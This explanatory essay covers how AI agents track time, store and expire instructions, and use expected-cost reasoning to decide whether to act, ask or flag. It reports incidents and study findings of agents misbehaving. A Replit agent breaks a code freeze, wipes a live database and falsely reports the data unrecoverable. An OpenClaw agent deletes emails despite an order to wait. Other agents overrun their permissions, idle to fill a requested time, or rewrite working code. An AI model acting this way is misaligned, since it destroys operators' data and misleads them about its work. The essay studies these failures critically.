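An agent that has until Friday to sell a holding needs to know when Friday comes. A human trader knows roughly what day and time it is without trying, but a language model receives only text, and nothing happens to it between messages. If an operator writes "is the queue empty yet?", the model gets the same words whether ten minutes or ten days have passed since the previous message. To tell the difference, it needs a timestamp on the message or a tool that reads a clock.

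A model can't sense how long its own work takes either. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (Garikaparthi, 2026) gives the example of a short piece of code that might take 4 seconds to generate on a powerful chip, 8 through an online service and 20 on a home computer. The model produces the same text in all three cases.

### Noticing that time has passed

Adding timestamps is easy, but models don't necessarily use them well. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (Cheng, Soltani Moakhar et al., 2025) tested this with conversations in which an agent looks something up, time passes, and the user asks a question that depends on the result. The agent can answer from what it already has or check again. A share price needs a fresh check after a few minutes, while a published regulation probably doesn't. At least five people judged each case, and the researchers kept the 3,016 cases with a clear preference.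 Each of the 18 models received a score averaging how often it checked when people would and how often it didn't when people wouldn't. A model that always checks scores 50%, the same as one that guesses.

The best model scored just over 55% without timestamps, and none scored more than 65% with a timestamp on every message. Timestamps made most models check more often, even in cases where people saw no need. A general reminder to be aware of elapsed time had little or no effect. Detailed example rules helped two of OpenAI's reasoning models considerably, and extra training on such cases produced large gains in small open models. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

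An agent could easily make this kind of mistake with an instruction such as "shut the server down once nobody is using it". If it saw no users at noon and reaches the shutdown step at three o'clock, it has to notice that its information is three hours old.

### Working to a deadline

*Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar, 2026) tested pairs of agents that had four, five or six minutes to negotiate a job offer. The agents had no clock. The program deducted simulated speaking time at 150 words a minute, so a typical 93-word message used 37 seconds. When both agents ran a chat version of OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and learned the time limit only at the start, they reached a deal in 12 of 300 negotiations. When every message also showed the seconds remaining, they reached a deal in 97 of 300.

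The same model made a deal at least 98% of the time when the limit was a number of messages instead of minutes, so it could negotiate under a limit as long as it could count what was left. A repeated note that the deadline was approaching, with no number in it, worked even better than the countdown, which suggests that not knowing the time was only part of the problem. Telling GPT-5.1 to estimate the remaining time before each move raised its success rate from 1.7% to 35.7%, but the same instruction made the smaller GPT-5-mini do slightly worse.

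The countdown made a statistically significant difference for only five of the ten model configurations that Sehgal and colleagues compared, partly because some made almost no deals with or without it. A harness can still easily show the remaining time with each message, and its designers should then test whether their agent acts on it.

### Judging how long a task will take

An operator who writes "have this done by five" relies on the agent to start early enough. Garikaparthi asked four models to estimate how long they would need for each of 68 short tasks. GPT-5's median estimate was about six times too long and GPT-4o's was 3.6 times too long, while the other two, both small open models, tended to underestimate.

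*AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) repeated the question on 222 tasks with much newer agents, which could check a clock. Their forecasts were still typically off by a factor of 2.6 for Anthropic's Fable 5.1, 2.9 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 3.8 for its GPT-5.6 Sol. Most forecasts were too high. An agent that expects a 15-minute job to take 40 minutes will still finish before five, but it may tell the operator that a feasible job can't be done in time.

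The agents were much better at estimating how long finished work had taken, provided that the record of the run contained timestamps and similar clues. Sol's estimates were typically within about 7% of the actual time with these clues, but were off by a factor of 5.4 after the researchers removed them. A harness that deletes timestamps to save space therefore removes most of the agent's information about elapsed time.

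The researchers also told the agents to work for "a full" number of minutes or hours, using three different durations for each task.

| Agent | Runs within 5% of the requested time | Typical factor by which runs missed it | Increase in working time when asked for 16 times as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 4% | 2.9 | 1.9 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 39% | 1.8 | 5.0 times |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63% | 1.2 | 12.1 times |

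Fable mostly took as long as the task needed, whatever the instruction. Astra kept time well but didn't always spend that time working. In 14 of its 49 punctual runs on tasks that required tools, it apparently finished early and then slept until the time was up.

Fable failed to follow the instruction when it finished early, because the instruction said "a full hour". But operators often write "spend an hour on this", which could mean a minimum, a maximum or a rough budget, and many would be happy to get a finished job after ten minutes. On nearly two thirds of tasks in the experiment, asking for the most time produced the same score as asking for the least. An agent that finishes early can report that it is done and how much time is left, which is more useful than sleeping for 50 minutes.

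### Storing an instruction for later

Suppose an operator writes, "When the lawyers approve the slides, send them to the client." Nobody will repeat the request when the approval arrives, so the agent has to remember it. Psychologists call this prospective memory, and several research groups tested it in agents in 2026.

In Liu and Gabriel (2026), in *PM-Bench*, an agent goes through a simulated week of 80 steps. It has to keep up an everyday activity while carrying out 81 delayed tasks, such as taking medicine at 21:00 or booking an appointment when a slot opens. Eleven updates cancel, change or reschedule tasks. Some cues appear only if the agent checks the clock, its email or another source. The score is

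F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

where TP is the number of tasks done at the right moment, FP the number of actions taken when they weren't due, and FN the number of due tasks missed. An agent that did 60 of the 81 tasks on time and took 20 wrong actions would score 120 / (120 + 20 + 21) ≈ 75%. The best method that Liu and Gabriel tested scored 65.1%. Prompting agents every 30 simulated minutes to consider checking their sources made them better at handling changed tasks, but it also led to many wrong actions.

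An agent can thus remember an instruction perfectly and carry it out at the wrong time. In the example, an email about revisions to the slides should remind the agent of the request without causing it to send anything. Bei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents*, built a system that keeps the two jobs apart:

1. It stores the goal, any condition for acting, whether the goal applies once or repeatedly, and a link to the original message. It doesn't choose the exact action yet.
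2. When something new happens, it selects the stored goals that might be affected and rereads the linked messages, including later changes of plan.
3. It compares these with the present situation and then acts, waits or looks for a specific missing fact.
4. After acting on a one-off goal, it removes the goal from the list. It also removes goals that the user has withdrawn.

With this system, Claude Sonnet 4.5's score on the simulated week rose from 52% to 76%, and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5's rose from 46% to 73%. When the system read only the most recent messages instead of the linked ones, Haiku's score fell by more than eight points and its false alarms more than doubled. In one example, the user cancelled a planned call to an insurance desk. The system stayed silent at the original time, but a rival system that looked up related memories proposed the call again.

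An agent also needs to check that a scheduled action still makes sense before carrying it out. *Proactive AI* (Yang, 2026) describes an assistant that prepares a message in the evening to wish the user luck at an interview the next day. If the user then mentions that the interview is cancelled, an ordinary timer will send the message anyway. Yang's design can instead schedule a time to reconsider, and write the message only then, if it is still appropriate.

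An agent could handle "shut it down at 18:00" the same way, by checking at 18:00 whether the situation still matches what the operator expected. The agent risks treating every check as a chance to reconsider the decision. An operator who chose 18:00 because the office closes then would want to hear that 40 people are working late, but wouldn't want the agent to postpone the shutdown because it has thought of a better time. The agent should check the assumptions behind the order and let the operator judge whether the order is a good one.

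An agent can act on time and still miss the deadline for the result. *Words to World* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) included 15 tasks with timing requirements in a simulated smart home. Anthropic's Opus 5, running in Claude Code, met every timing requirement on 10 of them. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's equivalent tool Codex, each did so on 8. The agents often scheduled an action but failed to get the device or the room into the required state by the deadline. An air conditioner that starts at 17:50 as scheduled may not cool a room by 18:00, so the agent should also schedule a temperature check.

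### Instructions that outlive their purpose

"From now on", "for this release" and "until I tell you" all give no end date. "From now on" has no end, "for this release" ends with an event that the agent may never hear about, and "until I tell you" ends with a message that the operator may forget to send.

Models can be poor at noticing that a reason has lapsed. *TriggerBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models would warn a user about an earlier problem, such as a security check that the user had switched off for debugging. With its reasoning effort set to high, GPT-5.2 gave the warning in 98% of cases where the problem still existed. When the user had already fixed the problem, or the facts had changed so that it no longer mattered, the model correctly gave no warning in only 44% of cases. The older GPT-4o warned the user in only 63% of cases where the problem still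 existed, but correctly gave no warning in 83% of cases where it no longer mattered. An agent that acts on a lapsed instruction could do much more damage than one that gives an unnecessary reminder.

Agents can also carry on after their permission has run out. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) lists "time" as one of four ways to exceed a permission, covering agents that persist or make new plans beyond the period the user intended. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did this at least once on 20% of the 648 tasks, and one of Alibaba's Qwen models did on 22%. Llama 4 Maverick did so on less than 1%, but it completed few of the tasks.

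These mistakes tended to come in the second half of a run, so Cao and colleagues suggest explicitly checking, late in a task, whether it is already complete. Because the researchers built a tempting shortcut into every task, the rates don't measure how often agents overrun in ordinary work. Each task also took place in a single session, so the benchmark can't test what happens to an order that has been forgotten for a month.

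Instruction files offer closer evidence about old orders. Programmers keep these files in a project to tell coding agents which conventions to follow, and seldom update them. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026) tested Claude Code and Codex on 40 small projects, built so that the file asked for one convention and all the existing code used another. When the agents added a feature to each project, they followed the outdated file in 90.1% of their choices.

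Claude Code reported the conflict in 79 of 80 runs but, in those runs, still followed the file in 86% of its choices. Codex rewrote working code to match the file in 20 of its 80 runs, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of those. Xu and Wu attribute this to training that gives instructions priority over anything a model reads through a tool. That training protects the model from malicious text in files and web pages, but it also gives an old instruction priority over the code, however much the code has changed.

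One sentence added to the user's own instruction file told the agent to follow the code when the two conflicted and to report the inconsistency. This raised the share of choices that matched the code from 4.2% to 91.4% and stopped the rewrites. But in every project tested, the file was the outdated source. If a team had just agreed on a new convention and written it down before changing any code, the same sentence would make agents follow the old one. A date beside each rule would help the agent tell the two situations apart.

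### Two orders to wait

An instruction can also disappear too early. In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, wrote on X that this seemed to have happened with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own computers. Yue had asked it to go through an email inbox, suggest what to delete or archive, and do nothing until told. It began deleting emails in bulk. Yue sent messages from a phone telling it to stop, but they had no effect, and Yue had to run to the computer to halt it.

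Yue said the same arrangement had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. The real inbox was so large that the software compressed the earlier conversation to make room, and the shortened version apparently left out the order to wait. Yue's explanation is plausible, because an order to wait produces no actions, so a summary of what the agent has done may easily omit it. Losing an order to wait is also worse than losing most orders. If an agent loses an order to delete some emails, they stay in the inbox.

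In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an application with a coding agent from Replit. He had declared a code freeze, a period during which nobody may change the software. According to Lemkin's posts, the agent nevertheless ran a command that wiped the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and almost 1,200 companies. It then told him that the data could not be recovered, which turned out to be false.

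The messages Lemkin published suggest that the agent hadn't lost this order, since it acknowledged the freeze and wrote that it had "panicked" when a query returned no data. That explanation is weak evidence of the cause, because a model can generate a convincing account of its behaviour without reliable access to what produced it. The freeze existed only as text, which the agent could disregard. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced a separation between development and live databases, and a mode for planning without changing code. Such barriers work whether an agent has forgotten an order or is ignoring it.

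### What to record

A stored instruction should state when it starts, what triggers it, when it ends, who issued it and what cancels it. Suppose that the head of IT writes on Monday, "From tonight, restart the mail server whenever it freezes, until we've installed the new version." The agent could store this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Original words | "From tonight, restart the mail server whenever it freezes, until we've installed the new version." |
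| Start | Monday at 18:00 (inferred from "tonight") |
| Trigger | The server hasn't responded for five minutes (inferred from "freezes"). Before restarting, check that nobody is repairing it. |
| End | Installation of the new version. If that hasn't happened in four weeks, ask whether the order still applies. |
| Issuer | The head of IT, Monday at 14:10 |
| Cancelled by | A message from the head of IT or the deputy |

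If the inferred entries are marked, the agent knows which ones to give up first when a later message contradicts them. The issuer's name shows whom to ask and, together with the last row, who can tell the agent to stop. In an emergency, the harness may need to let other people halt the agent temporarily too.

The record belongs outside the conversation, where compression can't remove it. Before the agent acts, the harness should show it any orders still in force. For a freeze or an order to wait, the harness can also block the forbidden actions until someone with authority lifts the order. It should handle "stop" itself, so that halting the agent doesn't depend on the model reading the message and complying.

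Many operators won't say when an order expires, so the agent has to set a review date. If that date passes and nobody has confirmed whether the order still applies, the safer course depends on the order. An agent that isn't sure whether a freeze still applies should keep to it, because ending a freeze too early can lead to the loss of a database. An agent that isn't sure whether it should still delete old backups every night should stop deleting them until it hears from whoever gave the order.

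## Calculating whether to act, ask or flag

An agent should keep to a doubtful freeze but pause a doubtful deletion because, in each case, one mistake would do much more harm than the other. Decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain, offers a way to calculate such comparisons. The calculation can include the burden of asking a question and of waiting for a reply.

### Expected cost and the value of an answer

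The expected cost of an action is the average of what it would cost under each reading, with likelier readings counting for more:

EC(a) = Σ P(r) × C(a, r)

P(r) is the probability that the operator meant reading r, which the agent has to infer from the wording and the situation. C(a, r) is how bad action a would be if the operator meant r, and Σ means the sum over all readings.

Suppose an operator writes "restart the mail server", and the agent thinks there is a 70% chance that this means tonight and a 30% chance that it means now. Restarting too early would interrupt staff and cost £50. Restarting too late would leave a fault in place all day and cost £200. The expected cost is 0.7 × £50 = £35 for restarting now and 0.3 × £200 = £60 for waiting, so the agent should restart now, even though the operator probably meant tonight.

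A question is worth asking only if the answer could change what the agent does. The engineer Ronald Howard developed this idea in 1966 as the value of information. This value is the lowest expected cost the agent can achieve without an answer, minus the expected cost of acting with one. In the example, a prompt and reliable answer would reduce the expected cost from £35 to nothing, so the answer is worth £35. In *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026), an agent subtracts the cost of asking from each question's value, asks the question with the highest result, and acts once no question is worth its cost.

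By this measure, even an informative question has no value if the answer wouldn't change what the agent does. For example, there is no value in asking why the operator wants the restart if the agent would restart the server now whatever the answer. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) compared a system that estimates this value with two that only try to reduce uncertainty. On ambiguous factual questions, with systems built on OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini and a language model playing the user, the other two had similar accuracy but asked the user 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions.

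### Thresholds for acting and asking

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) applied this kind of reasoning to LookOut, an assistant for Microsoft's email program Outlook. LookOut read each message the user opened and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. It then prepared an appointment, asked the user or did nothing. Horvitz used utilities, which measure how good an outcome is, but measuring how bad it is gives the same result.

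Let p be the probability that the user wants an appointment, c₁ the loss from making an unwanted one, and c₂ the loss from failing to make a wanted one.

1. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − p)c₁, because it is a mistake only if the user didn't want the appointment.
2. Doing nothing has an expected cost of pc₂.
3. The two are equal at p* = c₁ / (c₁ + c₂). Above this threshold, acting is cheaper.

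If an unwanted appointment has a loss of 3 (c₁) and a missed one has a loss of 1 (c₂), the threshold p* is 0.75. If LookOut can also ask, with a loss of q, two thresholds replace p*. Asking is better than doing nothing if p is above q/c₂, and better than acting if p is below 1 − q/c₁. If q is 0.3, LookOut should do nothing when p is below 0.3, ask when p is between 0.3 and 0.9, and act when p is above 0.9. If q is above 0.75, asking is never the best option.

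The thresholds depend on the situation. Horvitz notes that the threshold for acting is lower when a user is rushed, because they lose more if the assistant fails to act, and higher when a user is concentrating on something else, because they lose more from an unwanted interruption. People seem to weigh similar things. In experiments reported in *Act or Clarify?* (2026), they asked more questions when they were less certain what someone wanted, especially if an answer covering every possibility would have been burdensome to give.

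An agent with an instruction can rarely do nothing, because the operator wants something done. The formula still works if a second interpretation of the instruction replaces inaction as the alternative.

### A server with jobs still running

Suppose an operator writes "shut it down" about a server in the middle of a batch of jobs. The agent thinks there is an 80% chance that the operator meant "finish current work, then stop", which engineers call draining, and a 20% chance that the operator meant "stop abruptly". The costs, all invented for illustration, are as follows:

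- If the operator meant draining, an abrupt stop costs £100, because someone has to run the jobs again.
- If the operator meant an abrupt stop, every minute that the jobs keep running costs £10, whether or not the agent is draining the server. Draining takes 30 minutes, so it costs £300 in all.
- A question takes £5 of the operator's attention. A flag takes £3, since it needs no answer if the agent is right.
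- As a holding step, the agent can pause the jobs in memory. This costs £1 a minute if the operator meant draining, because the jobs finish late. It costs £2 a minute if the operator meant an abrupt stop, because paused jobs still lock a database that others need.
- Once the agent knows what the operator meant, doing it costs nothing more.

If the agent could only guess, the threshold for an abrupt stop would be 100 / (100 + 300) = 0.25. At 0.2, draining is the better guess, but its expected cost is still £60. The table adds the options that involve the operator, first assuming a reply in exactly five minutes, then assuming an equal chance of five minutes or an hour.

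| What the agent does | Reply in 5 minutes (£) | Reply in 5 or 60 minutes (£) |
|---|---|---|
| Pause the jobs and ask | 5 + 5 × (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 2) = 11 | 5 + 32.5 × 1.2 = 44 |
| Drain and flag | 3 + 0.2 × 50 = 13 | 3 + 0.2 × 175 = 38 |
| Ask and let the jobs run | 5 + 0.2 × 50 = 15 | 5 + 0.2 × 325 = 70 |
| Drain silently | 0.2 × 300 = 60 | 60 |
| Stop abruptly | 0.8 × 100 = 80 | 80 |

In the last column, 32.5 minutes is the average wait. The £175 is the average of £50 (if the operator corrects the agent after five minutes) and £300 (if the correction comes after the draining finishes). The £325 is the average of £50 and £600, because jobs that the agent leaves alone run for the whole hour.

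With a quick reply, pausing and asking is only £2 cheaper than the next-best option, so it would no longer be the cheapest if a question cost more than £7. The result also depends on how quick the reply is. If the agent knows the reply will take t minutes, pausing and asking costs 5 + 1.2t pounds, while draining and flagging costs 3 + 2t pounds for any t up to 30. Flagging is cheaper if the reply comes within two and a half minutes, and pausing is cheaper if it takes longer. If the reply will take more than about 46 minutes, the agent should drain the server silently, because no answer would be worth the wait.

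The agent needs to know how reply times vary as well as their average. If the reply always took 32.5 minutes, pausing and asking would still cost £44, but draining and flagging would cost £63 because the correction would always come too late. When half the replies come in five minutes, the correction often comes in time, and the cost of draining and flagging falls to £38.

### What reversibility is worth

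If the operator takes five minutes to reply, adding a flag reduces the expected cost of draining from £60 to £13. Adding one to an abrupt stop raises the expected cost from £80 to £83, because the jobs are gone before the operator can read the flag. An agent can switch from draining a server to stopping it abruptly at any moment, but it can't go back to draining after an abrupt stop.

Economists describe the same asymmetry in decisions about wilderness. A government that leaves a valley alone can still build there after it learns what the valley is worth, but it can't undo the damage once it builds. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that the chance to learn gives preservation extra value. The OECD calls this "quasi-option value" and defines it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. An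 agent gains this value only if it can learn something while it waits, so holding back gains it none when it can't reach anyone and has nothing left to check.

Agents need to know which of their actions people can reverse, and they can't learn this from their permissions. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) reports experiments with files, databases and browsers in which recovery depended on what the agent had saved beforehand and what had changed since. An agent can therefore sometimes make an action safer by saving data first. Suppose it could save the jobs' progress in one minute, which would cut the cost of a wrong abrupt stop from £100 to £5. Saving and then stopping would cost 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 5 = £6, less than any option in the table.

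Other preparation carries no such risk. *Revisable by Design* (2026) points out that an agent can always discard its own notes and conclusions but can only partly undo changes to the world. While the agent waits for a reply, it can safely check which jobs are running and how long they have left. But it should ask early, because handing over a decision helps most before the agent commits to a course of action. According to *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), the benefit may shrink as side effects build up.

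Agents can also become careless when an action is reversible, and an operator who doesn't know about a mistake can't reverse it in time. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) repeated part of a test with an action that users could undo. Agents acted more readily, and in one condition 11 of the 12 agents that acted told the user in half or fewer of the runs in which they acted.

### The case for holding steps

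In *Time-Critical Action* (2013, originally 1997), Horvitz and Seiver define the expected cost of delayed action as the expected value of acting well now minus that of acting well later. They stress that this cost depends on the "default state of control", meaning how the system behaves during the delay. For a patient who is bleeding internally, the harm from a slow journey to hospital depends partly on whether paramedics give fluids on the way.

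A holding step, in this case pausing the jobs, changes that default. Each minute of waiting has an expected cost of 0.2 × 10 = £2 if the jobs keep running, and 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = £1.20 if the agent pauses them. The saving is small because the operator probably wants the jobs to finish. If the chance of an abrupt order were below one in nine, pausing would cost more than letting them run. At an even chance, pausing would reduce the cost from £5 a minute to £1.50.

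The better argument for pausing is that it limits the damage if the agent's probabilities are wrong. If the reply takes five minutes, pausing and asking costs £10 if the operator meant draining and £15 if the operator meant an abrupt stop. Draining and flagging costs £3 in the first case and £53 in the second. Pausing therefore costs £7 more in the likely case, draining, but £38 less in the unlikely one.

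When LookOut couldn't determine which day a meeting was on, it showed the user the relevant week instead of guessing. Horvitz calls this a preference for "doing less" but doing it correctly.

A holding step needs a time limit. In the example with uncertain replies, an agent that has paused the jobs for five minutes without an answer knows that the reply is another 55 minutes away. Pausing until then would cost 55 × 1.2 = £66, so the agent should start draining them instead, which costs £60. Switching after five minutes reduces the plan's expected cost from £44 to 5 + 6 + 0.5 × 60 = £41. Draining and flagging from the start is still cheaper, at £38, and remains so unless the chance of a quick reply is above 80%.

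### When waiting does the harm

When replies may be slow, asking and letting the jobs run costs £70, which is £10 more than draining the server without a word.

The difference is much larger in an emergency. Suppose the probability of an abrupt order is 0.51, as in the earlier example of a rushed operator. With the same uncertain reply time, asking while letting the jobs run would cost about £171, and stopping them at once would cost £49. Pausing them, asking, and stopping them if no reply came within five minutes would cost about £37.

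Horvitz and Seiver distinguish urgency, where the loss from delay grows steadily, from a deadline, where waiting does little or no harm until a certain point. If the jobs are harmless but the server must be off before a power cut at 18:00, the agent can ask at noon and wait until 17:30 for a reply before it starts draining the server. It should start sooner if it isn't sure when the power will go off.

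Time spent thinking also delays action. An agent that spends ten minutes comparing interpretations of an instruction while a program deletes records would allow as much damage as one that waited ten minutes for an answer. *Time-Dependent Utility and Action Under Uncertainty* (Horvitz and Rutledge, 2013; first published 1991) describes Protos, a medical program that weighed the benefit of further calculation against the harm of delaying treatment. In one breathing emergency, it stopped calculating after 20 seconds. When the researchers lowered the harm assigned to delay, it continued for 40 seconds.

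### Can an agent trust its numbers?

An obvious objection is that the probabilities are invented. No long record of similar orders supports the figure of 0.2. But the agent seldom needs an exact figure. With a five-minute reply, the cheapest option changes at only three points:

| Probability that the operator meant an abrupt stop | Cheapest option |
|---|---|
| Below 1.2% | Drain silently |
| 1.2% to 16% | Drain and flag |
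| 16% to 86% | Pause the jobs and ask |
| Above 86% | Stop abruptly |

Both 0.2 and 0.51 lead to the same choice. Near a boundary, the two options are about equally good, so a small error does little harm. Protos used the same idea, so it could stop calculating as soon as one treatment was best across the whole range of probabilities still possible.

Overconfidence is a more serious problem. If the true probability of an abrupt order is 20% but the agent puts it at 1%, the agent will drain the server silently, at a true cost of £60. If it errs the other way and puts the probability at 50%, it will pause and ask, which is the right choice anyway. One remedy is to set a minimum probability for any reading the agent can't rule out. With a minimum of 5%, the overconfident agent would drain and flag, at a true cost of £13.

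Models may also fail to act on their own estimates. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, asked six small models for a probability and then for a decision with stated costs. With a plain prompt, between a quarter and a half of each model's decisions contradicted the probability it gave in the same response. The probabilities also moved by 16 to 24 percentage points, beyond normal random variation, when the models were given the costs. Extra training reduced both problems, and earlier tests found larger models fairly consistent. Still, a harness could ask for the probabilities before it reveals the costs, then calculate the decision in ordinary code.

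More reasoning doesn't necessarily help a model decide whether to ask. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that GPT-5.4-mini, when left to decide for itself, asked very few questions at reasoning settings above low. It apparently used the extra reasoning to improve its answer instead of considering whether it had understood the request.

Operators may not know the costs either, or may not have stated them. Here too, a rough figure can be enough. If a reply takes five minutes, stopping the jobs abruptly is better than pausing them and asking only if rerunning them would cost less than about £14. If the jobs have already been running all night, the agent can safely assume that rerunning them would cost more. But the agent first has to notice that a cost is missing. When Yamin and colleagues withheld one or both costs in half of their cases, untrained models given a plain prompt correctly said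 which costs were missing, if any, in only 11% to 43% of cases.

Expected cost is hardest to estimate when it includes rare disasters. Suppose that pausing the jobs has a tiny chance of corrupting the database, which would cost £1 million. A one-in-a-million chance would add £1 to the expected cost of pausing, but a one-in-10,000 chance would add £100 and make pausing the worst option in the table. Nobody could tell which probability is right from a few hundred past shutdowns.

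*CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) describes a version of this problem in a system that decides whether a robot should carry out an instruction, ask about it or refuse. In one version of the system, a language model classifies each instruction ten times as clear, ambiguous, infeasible or unsafe. Even if all ten answers are "clear", the system still gives a small probability to each of the other three categories. With Derner's penalties, the robot acts only if each of these probabilities is below about 3.6%. Raising the penalty for carrying out an unsafe instruction from 20 to 100 lowers the limit to about 0.9%.

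This version never carried out a clear instruction in two of the six model set-ups. A better version also had the model rate how ambiguous, infeasible and risky each instruction was, and used 432 labelled examples to learn how much to trust a unanimous vote. It avoided the problem and carried out none of the 142 unsafe test instructions. The test varied whether an instruction was clear and safe, so it applies only indirectly to timing. A minimum probability, like the 5% suggested above, can protect against overconfidence, but it can also stop an agent from ever acting when the possible harm is very large.

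### Worst-case rules and rules of thumb

A worst-case rule uses no probabilities and chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad. With a five-minute reply, it chooses pausing and asking, which can cost at most £15. When the reply may take an hour, pausing and asking can cost £125 and draining £300 or more, so the rule chooses an abrupt stop, which can cost at most £100. An abrupt stop has the highest expected cost, but the rule chooses it because it does not account for the 80% chance that the operator wanted the jobs to finish.

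The worst case works better as a limit. An operator can forbid any action that might cause a loss they couldn't bear, unless someone confirms the action, and let the agent compare the expected losses of the other actions. The agent then doesn't have to estimate whether the chance of disaster is one in 10,000 or one in a million.

Rules of thumb are quicker and easier to check than a calculation, but each suits only certain penalties for asking. Dong and colleagues gave a model a guessing game in which it could ask questions, with a penalty for each, and looked for the best fixed rule at each penalty level. At the two lowest levels, the best rule was to ask until the model was 90% confident. As the penalty rose, the best rule became asking five questions, then asking until the model was 50% confident, and finally not asking at all.

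Calculating the value of each question beat every fixed rule at the three smallest penalties for asking but lost at the two largest. At the largest penalty, it scored −0.96, while never asking scored 0. An accurate calculation would have shown that no question was worth the penalty, so the model probably overestimated how much the answers would help.

A designer can also do the calculation in advance and give the agent only the result. Horvitz let LookOut's users directly set the thresholds for asking and acting, and observed that any such threshold implies a judgment about how bad each outcome would be. For the server, the rule might be "If someone is on duty, pause the jobs and ask. Otherwise, drain the server and send a flag." The designer should record the judgments and reply times behind the rule, because the same rule would be wrong for a program that is deleting customer records.

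## Asking the right question at the right point, and flagging the rest

A rule such as "pause the jobs and ask" doesn't tell the agent what to ask. Take the fund from the earlier example, which owns £60 million of shares in company A and has bet £40 million against company B. Its operator writes "reduce exposure", and the agent is confident that this means bringing the net exposure of £20 million to zero. It is less sure about the method and the pace:

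| Reading | Probability |
|---|---|
| Sell £20 million of A today | 0.4 |
| Sell £20 million of A over three days | 0.4 |
| Hedge today | 0.1 |
| Hedge over three days | 0.1 |

### How far an answer narrows the readings

Entropy is a measure of how uncertain the agent is:

H = −Σ P(r) × log₂ P(r)

Entropy is measured in bits, and the answer to a question with two equally likely answers provides one bit of information. The four readings have an entropy of about 1.72 bits. A question's expected information gain is the current entropy minus the average entropy after the operator answers.

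| Question | Expected gain (bits) |
|---|---|
| "Shall I go ahead?" | 0 |
| "Should I sell or hedge?" | 0.72 |
| "Today, or over three days?" | 1.00 |
| "Should I sell today, sell over three days, or hedge?" | 1.52 |

A yes to the first question fits all four readings, so the agent learns nothing about which one the operator meant. The last question works best because it offers whole plans instead of asking about a single detail, and it leaves only the pace of a hedge open.

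When choosing a question, the agent should consider how much each mistake would cost as well as how far the answer would narrow the readings, because entropy measures only the narrowing. "Should I sell or hedge?" narrows the readings less than the question about pace, but the agent needs the answer before its first sale, since buying the shares back would cost money. It could ask about pace at lunchtime if both plans begin with the same sales in the morning. The agent should therefore base its final decision on the cost calculation. It lists the readings, works out how each answer would divide them, and drops any question whose answers would all lead to the same action.

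### Two methods from 2026

Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, trained a small model to ask questions on an agent's behalf. After each of the agent's tool calls, the small model either asks the user something or stays silent. In training, it earned this reward:

R = (1/L) × [ln P(G | x, Q, A) − ln P(G | x)]

G is a description of what the user really wants, L is its length, x is the conversation so far, Q is the question and A is the answer. The reward is positive if the exchange makes the true goal look more likely to the model, zero if the model asks nothing, and negative if the question only adds distracting text. The simulated user gave details only in reply to specific, relevant questions, so that the model couldn't earn rewards with vague ones.

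Across five agents, average success on customer-service tasks rose from 23.6% without questions to 27.3% when a trained model asked them. That model asked about 1.2 questions per task and added only 0.3 steps overall. An untrained model nearly five times its size asked 2.6 questions per task and slightly lowered success, to 23%. Most of the gain came from airline tasks, of which there were only 50.

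In one comparison, Deng and colleagues rewarded questions that another model rated highly, instead of questions that narrowed the goal. One agent then succeeded on 8% of the airline tasks, compared with 14.3% without questions, so a highly rated question can still be useless. Rewarding questions that narrow the goal requires knowing the true goal, which is possible in a training exercise but not with a real operator.

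An agent may also be unsure for reasons that asking the user wouldn't resolve, such as when it fully understands the request but finds the task hard. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, had agents report two numbers at each step, one for their confidence in the next action and one for how incomplete the request seemed. The second number was 0 if the request settled everything, 0.5 if it left open a choice on which the user probably had a preference, and 1 if critical details were missing. The agent had to ask if this number was 0.5 or higher.

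Matsnev tested five models on shopping and household tasks, removing details from half of the tasks. Average F1, which penalises both missed and needless questions, rose from 0.18 to 0.46 on shopping and from 0.39 to 0.68 on household tasks, compared with agents that reported only a single confidence number. GPT-5.1 still asked about only one in ten of the incomplete shopping requests. Average task success over five benchmarks also fell from 28.6% to 27%, apparently because agents spent their reasoning on whether the request was clear instead of on the task. An operator could also have the agent score timing and manner separately, though Matsnev didn't test that.

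### What happens when a long task loses a detail

Both methods assume that the agent can notice a gap. *LHAW* tests this by removing details from complete instructions for long tasks:

1. A language model picks out details that someone could remove. It scores how badly a wrong guess would damage the task and how easily an agent could work out the right answer, and gives priority to damaging details that are hard to guess.
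2. The model deletes the detail, or replaces it with vague or generic words. In one task, the colour "skyblue (#87CEEB)" disappears, becomes "a specific shade of blue" or becomes "an appropriate color".
3. Agents attempt each version several times. The researchers call a version "outcome-critical" if every attempt fails, "divergent" if results vary and "benign" if the agents reliably succeed. They discard versions that have turned into different but complete tasks.

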